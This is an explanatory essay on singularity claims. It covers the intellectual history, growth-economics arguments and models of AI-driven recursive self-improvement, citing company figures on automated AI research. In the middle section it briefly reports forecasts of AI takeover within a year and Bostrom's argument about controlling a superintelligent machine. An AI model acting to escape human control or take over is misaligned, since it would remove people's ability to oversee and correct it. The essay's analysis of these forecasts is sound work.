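# Are we the last generation before a technological singularity? The claim and how it is assessed

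## What does it mean to call this the last generation before a singularity?

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology, usually machine intelligence, changes the world so fast or so deeply that past experience no longer helps people predict what comes next. Some writers add that the present generation is the last to live most of its life before that point and the last with the bodies and brains that evolution produced, and that what it does now will shape everything that follows. The modern form of the idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it circulated among mathematicians, science-fiction writers, futurists and a few philosophers. In 2026, senior people at several of the largest AI companies publicly adopted it.

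In a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, published in October 2026 in *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that "the singularity is here". He meant that AI systems have begun to speed up science and technology to a pace humans will struggle to follow. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had put it more loosely in July ("We're now, like, in the singularity"), according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The founders of the payments company Stripe gave investors a starting date, January 1st. According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), their reasons were business figures: incorporations through Stripe's company-founding service had more than doubled, and new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year. These increases are large, but ordinary statistics can still describe them. Most of the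 2026 announcements make more sense as claims that a process has started than as claims that past experience is already no guide to the future.

Some researchers reject even the weaker reading. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that after Elon Musk posted "Welcome to the singularity" in November, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

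Other writers start from people rather than machines. The astronomer Seth Shostak (2016), in *Could this be humanity's last century?*, suggested that his readers' children and grandchildren may matter more than every previous generation, and may begin the last act for the species. A columnist in the Macau Daily Times, in *The end of the traditional human era*, thinks that humanity in its age-old form may have reached its "final chapter", but adds that this need not mean extinction. *Is This the Singularity?* (2026), a newsletter essay, opens by predicting that machines are about to overtake us and claiming that what the world is like afterwards depends on choices people make now. A reader could accept the prediction without accepting that people's choices will decide what follows.

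### From Good to Parfit

The core argument about machines comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He opened his abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building it early, which is close to the reverse of what most people who worry about AI now believe.

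The word "singularity", which Good did not use for this, got its present sense from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge traced the word to John von Neumann's remark that technical progress was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas his own version required minds greater than human ones. He expected the means to create them within thirty years and wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

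Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The last two would alter or extend people, and he suspected that building up from human minds would be easier than building a mind from nothing. So for Vinge, the human era might end because humans had become something else, though he also considered physical extinction possible.

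Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made that transformation his main subject. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* described people overcoming "the limitations of our biological bodies and brain", as Kahn quotes him, by merging with computers. Kurzweil expected the present order to last about two more generations, according to the Blog of the APA's *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024). *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek's review of the book's 2024 sequel, criticizes Kurzweil for neglecting the ethical and social dilemmas such changes would bring.

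The biophysicist Gregory Stock reached a similar conclusion from genetics. In *The Last Human*, Stock (2002) argued that parents who choose and edit their children's genes could, over time, produce descendants too different from us to count as human in today's sense. He called this a "pseudoextinction" because the lineage would continue. It would result from humanity's success and would not require an ultraintelligent machine.

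A separate line of thought began with the risk of self-destruction. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in 1994 that, on many planets, intelligent life might evolve, discover science, and suddenly gain the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations would limit what they may do and survive this "time of perils", while others would perish. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, believes that Sagan influenced Derek Parfit, the moral philosopher whose phrase supplied MacAskill's title. Parfit had written in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. He went further in 2011, writing near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* that "We live during the hinge of history."

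The sentences around that remark contain nearly everything that later writers put into the idea. Parfit observed that the world has never changed so fast, and he expected that people would soon have greater powers to transform "not only our surroundings, but ourselves and our successors". He thought that if we act wisely, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", after which our descendants could spread through the galaxy. As MacAskill points out, Parfit's written work asserts the conclusion without arguing for it.

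### Four claims

Someone who calls this the last generation before a singularity may be making any of these claims, or all of them:

1. A technological break is near.
2. People now alive are the last unaugmented humans.
3. Existential risk is high now and will later fall.
4. People now alive have unusual influence over the long future.

An unaugmented human is a person whose body, brain and genome have not been deliberately altered to exceed the normal human range. Enhancement means altering a person to exceed that range rather than to cure disease, so whether a treatment counts as enhancement depends on its purpose and the person's starting point. Stock gives the example of erythropoietin, a hormone that increases the blood's capacity to carry oxygen. It is medicine for a patient with anaemia, but an enhancement for a racing cyclist, whose endurance it can raise by 10 to 15 percent. Since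 doped cyclists already exist, a sensible version of the claim about the last unaugmented humans has to concern what is normal in a population, and probably changes much deeper than a higher blood count.

Tools outside the body do not count as augmentation here, because if they did, the last unaugmented humans would have died before anyone invented writing, and the claim would not be a prediction. Vinge did count them, treating a scientist with a good workstation as a case of amplified intelligence. Kurzweil still does, describing the machines we build as a way of "expanding who we are" in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026).

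Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world in which everyone survives under a tyranny that can never end would meet the second part of this definition. People dispute whether deep enhancement would too. Stock sees it as a lineage continuing in another form. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune also quotes, warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves might be ending their lives without knowing it. If Schneider is right and everyone enhances, the step that Kurzweil welcomes would be a catastrophe, even though it would look like progress to the people taking it.

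The claim about influence matters most to longtermists, who hold that effects on the very long-run future are a key moral priority or, in the strong version, the main one. They reason that if civilisation might last for billions of years, nearly all the people our actions could affect have not yet been born, and slightly improving their prospects may do more good than greatly helping people today.

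Nobody knows what an act will do over such a span, so longtermists compare acts by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In MacAskill's example, a decision about how to spend some money is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. You have a 60% chance of getting it right, so the money has an expected value of 0.6 if you spend it. Someone in the future who knows more has an 80% chance, so it has an expected value of 0.8 if they spend it. It is therefore better to pass the money on, even though you might have chosen well and they might still choose badly. MacAskill similarly defines the influence of a time by how much good people can expect to do with their resources then, not by how dramatic the events are.

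### Why none of the four follows from another

Each of these claims could be true while the other three are false. A few invented cases show how.

Suppose that in 2035 machines start making a century's worth of discoveries every year. They are harmless, no government could have stopped or redirected them, and humans are content as they are and never alter themselves. A singularity has happened, but nothing anyone did in 2026 made any difference to it. If the same machines also offered safe improvements to memory and lifespan, and every parent accepted them for their children, people now alive would be the last unaugmented generation, but they would still have no special influence. Coming last would then be a matter of timing, much like having grown up just before the telephone.

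There could also be a last unaugmented generation without a singularity. Suppose gene editing spreads over the next few decades as undramatically as vaccination did, until all children have it, while the economy grows at 2% a year and computers remain tools. Historians would find no break, but they could still identify the last unedited generation.

A time of perils can happen without a singularity. Suppose AI research stalls for good next year and governments ban genetic enhancement, but the nuclear powers don't disarm until about 2150, and their arsenals could end civilisation before then. People living through that period have unusual influence if they can reduce the danger from the weapons. If the danger came instead from a stream of comets that crossed the Earth's path for two centuries and that no rocket could deflect, it would be just as great, but people would not have that influence.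 MacAskill makes the general point that a high risk of extinction that nobody can reduce would interest historians but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

A generation could also have great influence over the future without superhuman machines, altered human genomes or a threat to humanity's prospects. If all states agreed in 2040 to adopt a world constitution that nobody could ever amend, their delegates might have to choose between two decent drafts, one much better than the other. The delegates, and anyone who could sway them, would then decide the rules that every later generation lives under.

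These cases only concern logic, and the claims may well be connected in fact. Many people who hold one claim argue that it leads to another. The tightest such argument in MacAskill's chapter comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that controlling a machine far cleverer than humans is probably "the last challenge we will ever face", because the machine's goals could determine how the universe's resources are used from then on. In this argument, the break creates the danger, and the influence comes from the chance to set the machine's goals. But anyone who argues this way has to defend every step, and evidence that such machines are coming soon supports only the first.

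Some of the links are also in tension, because the harder the singularity is to stop, the less room there may be for anyone to influence it. Vinge wrote that the singularity will happen if it can, whatever governments decide, but he also insisted that people have the freedom to set its initial conditions. These views are consistent, but the second depends on how much early choices can affect the outcome, and he admitted that the right choices may not be clear.

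### A year, a generation, a century

The claims also come with very different time windows, and the shortest are recent. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that how humanity acts "over the next year" will greatly affect the world we end up in, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026), who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found people there discussing self-improving AI as perhaps months away. The same month the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thought many people had moved their forecasts too far, and told his readers to be prepared for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

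| Who | What they expect | Window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | material risk of AI takeover | 6 to 12 months from November 2026 |
| Wang, in Common Dreams | human choices of great consequence | the next year |
| Vinge | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, in the Blog of the APA | merger with smart machines | two generations from 2005 |
| Shostak | perhaps the last act for the species | this century |
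| Parfit, in MacAskill | the most dangerous and decisive period | the next few centuries |
| Stock | people "much more than simply human" | well before the year 3000 |

Evidence that a particular year is decisive is also some evidence that the century containing it is decisive. The reverse inference is much weaker. If Parfit was right and the decisive period lasts three hundred years, it spans ten generations of thirty years each. If nothing singles out one of them, the chance that ours is the most important is one in ten.

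Popular accounts often shift from the long window to the short one. History News Network's *Are We Living at the "Hinge of History"?* begins with events "in our century", moves on to the idea that "those alive today" are uniquely influential, and credits that idea to Parfit. Its quotation from him stops just before the sentence in which he names his own window, the next few centuries. Parfit himself blurred the two in a 2015 talk, when he said that we are living now at the most critical part of human history. His argument, recorded by MacAskill, was that a large asteroid or some other disaster could end humanity until people have settled other planets. That is a reason to think the danger lasts as long as settlement takes, but not to single out people born in the twentieth century over their great-grandchildren.

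"Generation" is also ambiguous because the births of people now alive span about a hundred years. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, separates out those born after 2022 as "Generation AI". On Kurzweil's latest timetable, as the Blog of the APA describes it, a baby born in 2024 will be finishing college when the singularity arrives. She would live most of her life after it, so she does not belong to the pre-singularity generation. Whether she counts among the last unaugmented humans depends on biology that nobody has yet worked out, particularly whether enhancements will work on adults or only on embryos.

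## In what measurable ways is the present unlike the rest of history?

The present stands out most clearly for how fast the world economy grows, which is roughly 3% in an ordinary year. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes that on a chart of the economy starting in 5000 BC, the line goes nearly vertical in the last two centuries. Most people treat this growth as normal because it has been a few percent a year for longer than anyone alive can remember. Karnofsky thinks they are considering too short a period, since growth looks steady on a chart that starts in 1950.

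### Why growth like today's can't last

MacAskill illustrates the problem with a lower growth rate, 2% a year. At that rate output doubles about every 35 years, so in ten thousand years it would double about 286 times and grow by a factor of roughly 10⁸⁶. MacAskill divides this by the number of atoms in the galaxy and gets 10¹⁹ times today's world output per atom, which implies about 10⁶⁷ atoms. Using Karnofsky's upper estimate of 10⁷⁰ atoms would lower the result to 10¹⁶, which is hardly more believable.

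The argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who assumed a doubling every 15 years in his post *Limits to growth* (2009). After ten thousand years at that rate, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, according to the passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes in *The future of growth* (2017). It would take three thousand years to reach one such person per atom.

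One objection, from a 2009 Econlib post, is that economics is about value, not matter, so growth could go on forever inside simulations if people accept virtual goods in place of real ones. This objection has some merit, since MacAskill himself notes that the US economy grew by about 50% over twenty years without using more energy.

Karnofsky's reply, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, makes assumptions that strongly favor the objection. He values the best second of someone's life, implausibly, at a full year of today's world output. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second is that good. An economy growing at 2% a year would reach that total value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be about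 20 billion times better than that perfect year.

He concedes that this isn't a proof. A commenter in the forum discussion of *This Can't Go On* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who told Hanson in 2009 that even if a region of space can hold only finitely many distinguishable states, we learn only that a limit exists, not where it is. Still, a trend about two centuries old isn't enough reason to expect 2% growth for ten thousand years.

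Energy may impose a much earlier limit. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, people would have to cover all the land on Earth with solar panels within 350 years. They would need the Sun's entire output within about 1,350 years, and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. How much this limits the economy depends on how long output can keep growing faster than energy use.

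By any of these figures, fast growth fits into a small part of a long history. Ten thousand years is 1% of a million years and 0.001% of a billion years.

Karnofsky sees three ways for the present pattern of growth to end. In stagnation, growth fades until the economy stops getting bigger. In an explosion, growth speeds up until it hits physical limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe kills everyone or destroys so much that civilisation never again grows as it does today. Karnofsky calculates that an explosion would reach the physical limits within about 250 years if the economy doubled every year, and within about 20 if it doubled every month.

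### Is the past a staircase or a curve?

Economic growth is much faster than it was in the distant past, though it has slowed since 1975. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates, lists how long world output took to double. The first doubling after AD 0 took 1,000 years, and the next took 600. The doubling that ended in 1975 took only 15 years, but the next took 20 and the one after that more than 20.

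Whether this history suggests another acceleration depends partly on its shape. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described it as a series of "modes", in each of which the economy grows at a constant rate until a faster mode takes over. He fitted two versions of this model to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. One adds the modes together. The other, which he preferred, also lets neighbouring modes help or displace each other, so that a transition can be gradual or sudden.

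| Mode | Doubling time (simple sum) | Became dominant | Doubling time (preferred version) | Became dominant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the preferred version, each mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next step were as large as the earlier ones, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's dates for this step are much less firm. Depending on what he assumes stays constant from one mode to the next, it should already have come in 1976 or 1996, or should come around 2070 or in 2120. He is extrapolating from two or three transitions, and in the abstract of his final version he writes only that the pattern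 "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

The preferred version also implies that growth should have been rising since Hanson wrote, but it hasn't been. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, and Hanson explained the slower growth of his own day by saying that the world was midway through a long transition to that rate.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve rather than a series of steps to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise as the economy gets larger. He added random shocks to represent events like the Black Death and ran the model thousands of times.

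In his simplest illustration of why growth might accelerate, an economy starts with one unit each of workers, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, people then add four units to each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. In the next generation it would rise 49-fold.

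If a process like this continues, it reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman's median date for this is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. He doesn't think output will become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the model omits something that will start to matter, such as the time people need to adopt inventions. When he added depletable natural resources to the model, output crashed instead of exploding. He concludes that the human economy looks unstable, and he takes both outcomes seriously.

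In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Its growth rate peaked eight years later, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating such curves.

Roodman also tested his model by fitting it to the data up to each date and comparing its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, so the industrial revolution looks like a real break, consistent with Hanson's staircase. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts, and these are the decades that matter most for a forecast about 2047.

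### Weak data and slowing growth

Nobody measured world output before about 1800. Most people lived near subsistence, so scholars estimate how many there were and multiply by a subsistence income. Roodman's starting figure is 4 million people times $400 a year. The population estimates are partly guesswork. McEvedy and Jones, whose figures many researchers use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, apparently Roodman, doubts that "fancy math" on such data gives more insight than verbal debate.

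These doubts weaken Hanson's and Roodman's arguments far more than Karnofsky's. His claim that growth of a few percent a year is new requires only that the economy of 5000 BC was tiny, which it must have been. But choosing between a staircase and a curve, or dating the next acceleration, requires growth rates for periods when the error in the estimates may be as large as the growth.

The slowdown is a more serious problem for anyone expecting an explosion. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk puts peak world growth at about 5.9% a year, in 1965. Output has since doubled three times, and by 2017 growth had fallen to around 3.5%. In earlier history, apart from rare fluctuations, growth was always faster after three doublings. The essay concludes that nobody should be more than about 90% sure that growth will ever be faster than it is now. It also considers a model in which the decline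 in growth mirrors its rise, reaching 1% a year in about 2082. That symmetry is only an assumption, but growth may plausibly have peaked already.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) finds that income per person in countries at the technological frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, whereas world output accelerated over ten thousand years. Davidson thinks population can explain both facts. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people.

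The same reasoning makes falling birth rates a threat to ordinary economic growth. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that in the most plausible models new ideas get harder to find, so even a steady growth rate needs a growing population. World population growth fell from 2.1% a year in 1968 to about half that by 2020. MacAskill, citing the economist Charles Jones's work on declining populations, thinks economic growth could slow or turn negative by the end of the coming century.

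Machines that do the work of researchers could restore the loop without more births, which is why nearly all recent forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. Ten years at that rate would multiply output almost fourteenfold. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add a total of about 1.25% to output over ten years.

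*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is much closer to Aschenbrenner's view. It argues that human labour is the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth, and that once AI and robots replace it, output could double every few years or even months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that rich economies already find it extremely hard to sustain 3% growth, though it too expects AI to speed up science. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds preliminary evidence that years of AI progress could happen in months. That would be faster progress in one industry, and it would not settle how much the rest of the economy would gain. World growth has so far stayed within its ordinary range.

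### Few people, close together

The present is also unusual because all humans live on one planet and almost any of them can contact almost any other within seconds. If civilisation spreads to other stars, this won't be true for most people who ever live. The nearest star system is four light-years away, so a question and its answer would take at least eight years. A one-way message across the galaxy would take about 100,000 years.

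MacAskill thinks people now could have an unusual ability to affect civilisation as a whole, because humanity still lives on one planet. Today one person is about one in 8 billion. If people settled the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars and each system held as many people as Earth does, one person's share of humanity would be 100 billion times smaller. A fixed sum of money would shrink by the same factor as a share of total wealth.

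The present is special for combining a small population with fast communication. In 10,000 BC there were only 4 million people, on Roodman's figures, so each made up a share of humanity about two thousand times larger than a person does today. But they had no power over the whole, because they couldn't reach most of the others and didn't know they existed. The combination is recent, and it could last a very long time. MacAskill suspects that people may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even after they settle the rest of the solar system, influencing everyone will be fairly easy, since light crosses the asteroid belt's full diameter in about an hour.

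### Thousands of years, or this century?

MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument that we live at an unusually influential time. If the long future depends on how people handle particular inventions, such as AI or new weapons, then a period of rapid invention is more likely to contain the ones that matter. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares civilisation to a balloon on which any patterns present during inflation get stretched across the whole surface. But the Center also acknowledges that influence might instead be greatest when absolute growth is highest, or when there are fewest people. MacAskill adds that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces the influence of people who care about the distant future.

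If the argument works anyway, then according to MacAskill, anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within our ten thousand years. That is surprisingly high for so short a period if civilisation could last for billions of years. But if that 10% is spread evenly over the hundred centuries, this century's chance is one in a thousand, and a thirty-year generation's is about one in three thousand.

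Someone who wants to improve the long-term future can spend money now or leave it to people in 2226. Those people may also live on one planet in a growing economy, so growth alone gives no reason to spend the money now rather than then.

However, the unusual features of the present do make the claim about our own time less outlandish. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* supposes that the next thousand years contain one twenty-year period when altruists should spend their resources instead of passing them on. Without other evidence, the chance that we are in that period is 1 in 50. The essay treats this as a reason for scepticism, but one that good evidence could overcome.

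If growth slowed permanently, the period of fast growth would be short. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's symmetric model, growth is above 1% a year only from about 1830 to 2082, or roughly eight generations, and it was fastest when today's pensioners were young. But the most important inventions might still come later, during centuries of slow growth, so we couldn't say which generation has the most influence.

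Karnofsky estimates that this will probably be one of the eighty or so fastest-growing centuries ever, and that an explosion in economic growth could make it the fastest by a long way. The second claim needs evidence that an explosion is coming within decades. The limit that the number of atoms places on growth provides none, because another thousand years of 2% growth would make the economy about 400 million times larger and still leave it far below that limit.

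## Why do some researchers expect machine intelligence to bring a break within decades?

Most people who expect a break within decades think it will come from AI that does the research behind better AI. Good put the idea in a few sentences in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split it into three premises, which people can then dispute one at a time:

1. Before long, there will be AI as intelligent as humans.
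2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human. Chalmers calls this AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He calls this AI++.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make more intelligent ones, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a general loss of interest. His time limits are also long, since "before long" can mean within centuries and "soon" within decades. You could accept all three premises and still not expect a singularity in your lifetime. Predicting a near date requires evidence about current AI, which the argument doesn't include.

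Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a kind of machine, so engineers could in principle copy how it works. And evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people who can plan ought to manage it too. These are good reasons to think such AI is possible, but they are little help in predicting when it will arrive.

The step to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to reliably produce a genius. Chalmers therefore requires an "extendible" method, one that people can improve to get a more intelligent result. Today's AI seems to meet this requirement, since developers have for years built better models by training them with more data and computing power.

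The step to AI++ is the hardest to defend. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) describes the reasoning as a simple induction: if there is intelligence of degree n, we can expect degree n+1 eventually, whatever n is. But the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a system could improve forever without getting beyond double its starting level, if each gain in intelligence is half the previous one. If each generation is instead 10% better than the last, the system is more than ten times better after 25 generations. Chalmers needs something like the second pattern, so he assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence.

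The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in an article for the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but it describes AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which gives forecasters nothing to measure.

### How strong does the feedback have to be?

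Economists get round this by measuring something narrower than intelligence. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let L be the amount of research labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which

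growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers never changes, growth slows as A rises.

If AI does the research, L rises in step with A instead of staying fixed, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

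| Who does the research | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed human staff | 0.8 | 1.74 times as long | 344 years |
| A fixed human staff | 1.25 | 2.38 times as long | about 4,200 years |
| AI | 0.8 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years |
| AI | 1.25 | 1.19 times as long | 24.6 years |

In the third row, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years, which is the mathematical form of the intelligence explosion. In the last row, growth keeps slowing, but AI researchers still do work in 25 years that would take a fixed human staff millennia. Automated research could therefore transform the field without an intelligence explosion.

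Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. Real progress has been similar in size. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on one standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This took seven years rather than centuries because AI companies kept adding researchers and chips. The leading companies have been growing their staff two- to threefold a year.

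The return to research is the ratio λ/β, which is 1.25 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the other. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both cases lie well inside that range, so the estimate slightly favours an explosion but is far too uncertain to establish one. Cunningham and colleagues use exactly 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, each doubling would take as long as the last.

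### Chips, experiments and physical limits

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis. He thinks the growth it requires is implausibly fast and sustained, because good ideas get harder to find, research runs into bottlenecks, and physical processes have limits.

Cunningham and colleagues report that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI find the same. Defenders can accept this, since β already measures it. They reply that AI could supply the extra research effort needed. That answers the objection only if the return to research is high enough, so the dispute is over the size of that return, which nobody has measured well.

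Bottlenecks are a bigger problem for the accelerating case, which assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. They might not if they have to share the same chips for their experiments. Suppose that doubling the researchers, with the same chips, raises research output by only 62%. With β at 0.8, each doubling of A would then take about 7% longer than the last, so there would be no explosion. Any increase below 74% would also rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Attempts to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips have been inconclusive.

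Computing power matters for training as well. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the same paper discusses, found that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large models. In an extreme version of this, better algorithms would raise a model's ability only up to a limit set by the computing power used to train it. AI researchers could then discover years' worth of improvements in a week, but most would be useless until someone built more data centres.

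Some parts of AI software are also close to their maximum possible efficiency. A program already running at 50% of that maximum can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at improving, after which everything else limits progress.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the time taken to go round the loop once rapidly approaches zero. In the accelerating case above, the nineteenth doubling has to take about a month and the fifty-first about nine hours. If developers need a month to train and test each new model, the curve must flatten long before then. Ord also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity, which he thinks people have neglected.

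*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 16 of the 25 people in the field who were interviewed named constraints that could limit progress towards autonomous research. One thought data would determine how far self-improvement could go. Two thought AI could easily produce plenty of research ideas, and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. Another pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, so a system that judges them badly would waste most of its effort. Sceptics thought AI would need fundamental breakthroughs to keep improving without human oversight.

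The best reply to the bottleneck objection is that money can relieve some bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. When they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors in a simple simulation, the economy reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but much of the sceptics' doubt is about whether it will.

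None of these limits implies that AI will stop near the human level. A process that levels off after making AI a thousand times more efficient would still produce a break, even though growth never becomes infinite. So the limits count against the more extravagant versions of the singularity, but nearly all of them are compatible with the world of 2045 being unrecognisable.

### What AI companies say about their own research

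CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 where experts discussed automating AI research. Some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Figures published since then make the second view harder to hold, although nearly all of them are self-reported by companies.

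Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets of code from chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, and code output per person has risen eightfold. Code output is easy to count, but this increase does not necessarily mean that progress has risen by the same amount.

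Anthropic also estimates that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The increase is large, but its effect on speed may still be modest. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go only 35% faster. If AI did 90% instantly, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which are presumably the hardest to automate.

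OpenAI says its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. According to a company chart reproduced in Willison (2026), its median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. The company said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Spending $600 a day suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much research the money buys.

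There is less evidence about research judgment, which many people consider the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic compared the decisions that human researchers and Claude made in AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

Outsiders have begun to check such claims. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and published its assessment in November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites the assessment in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up progress at the frontier.

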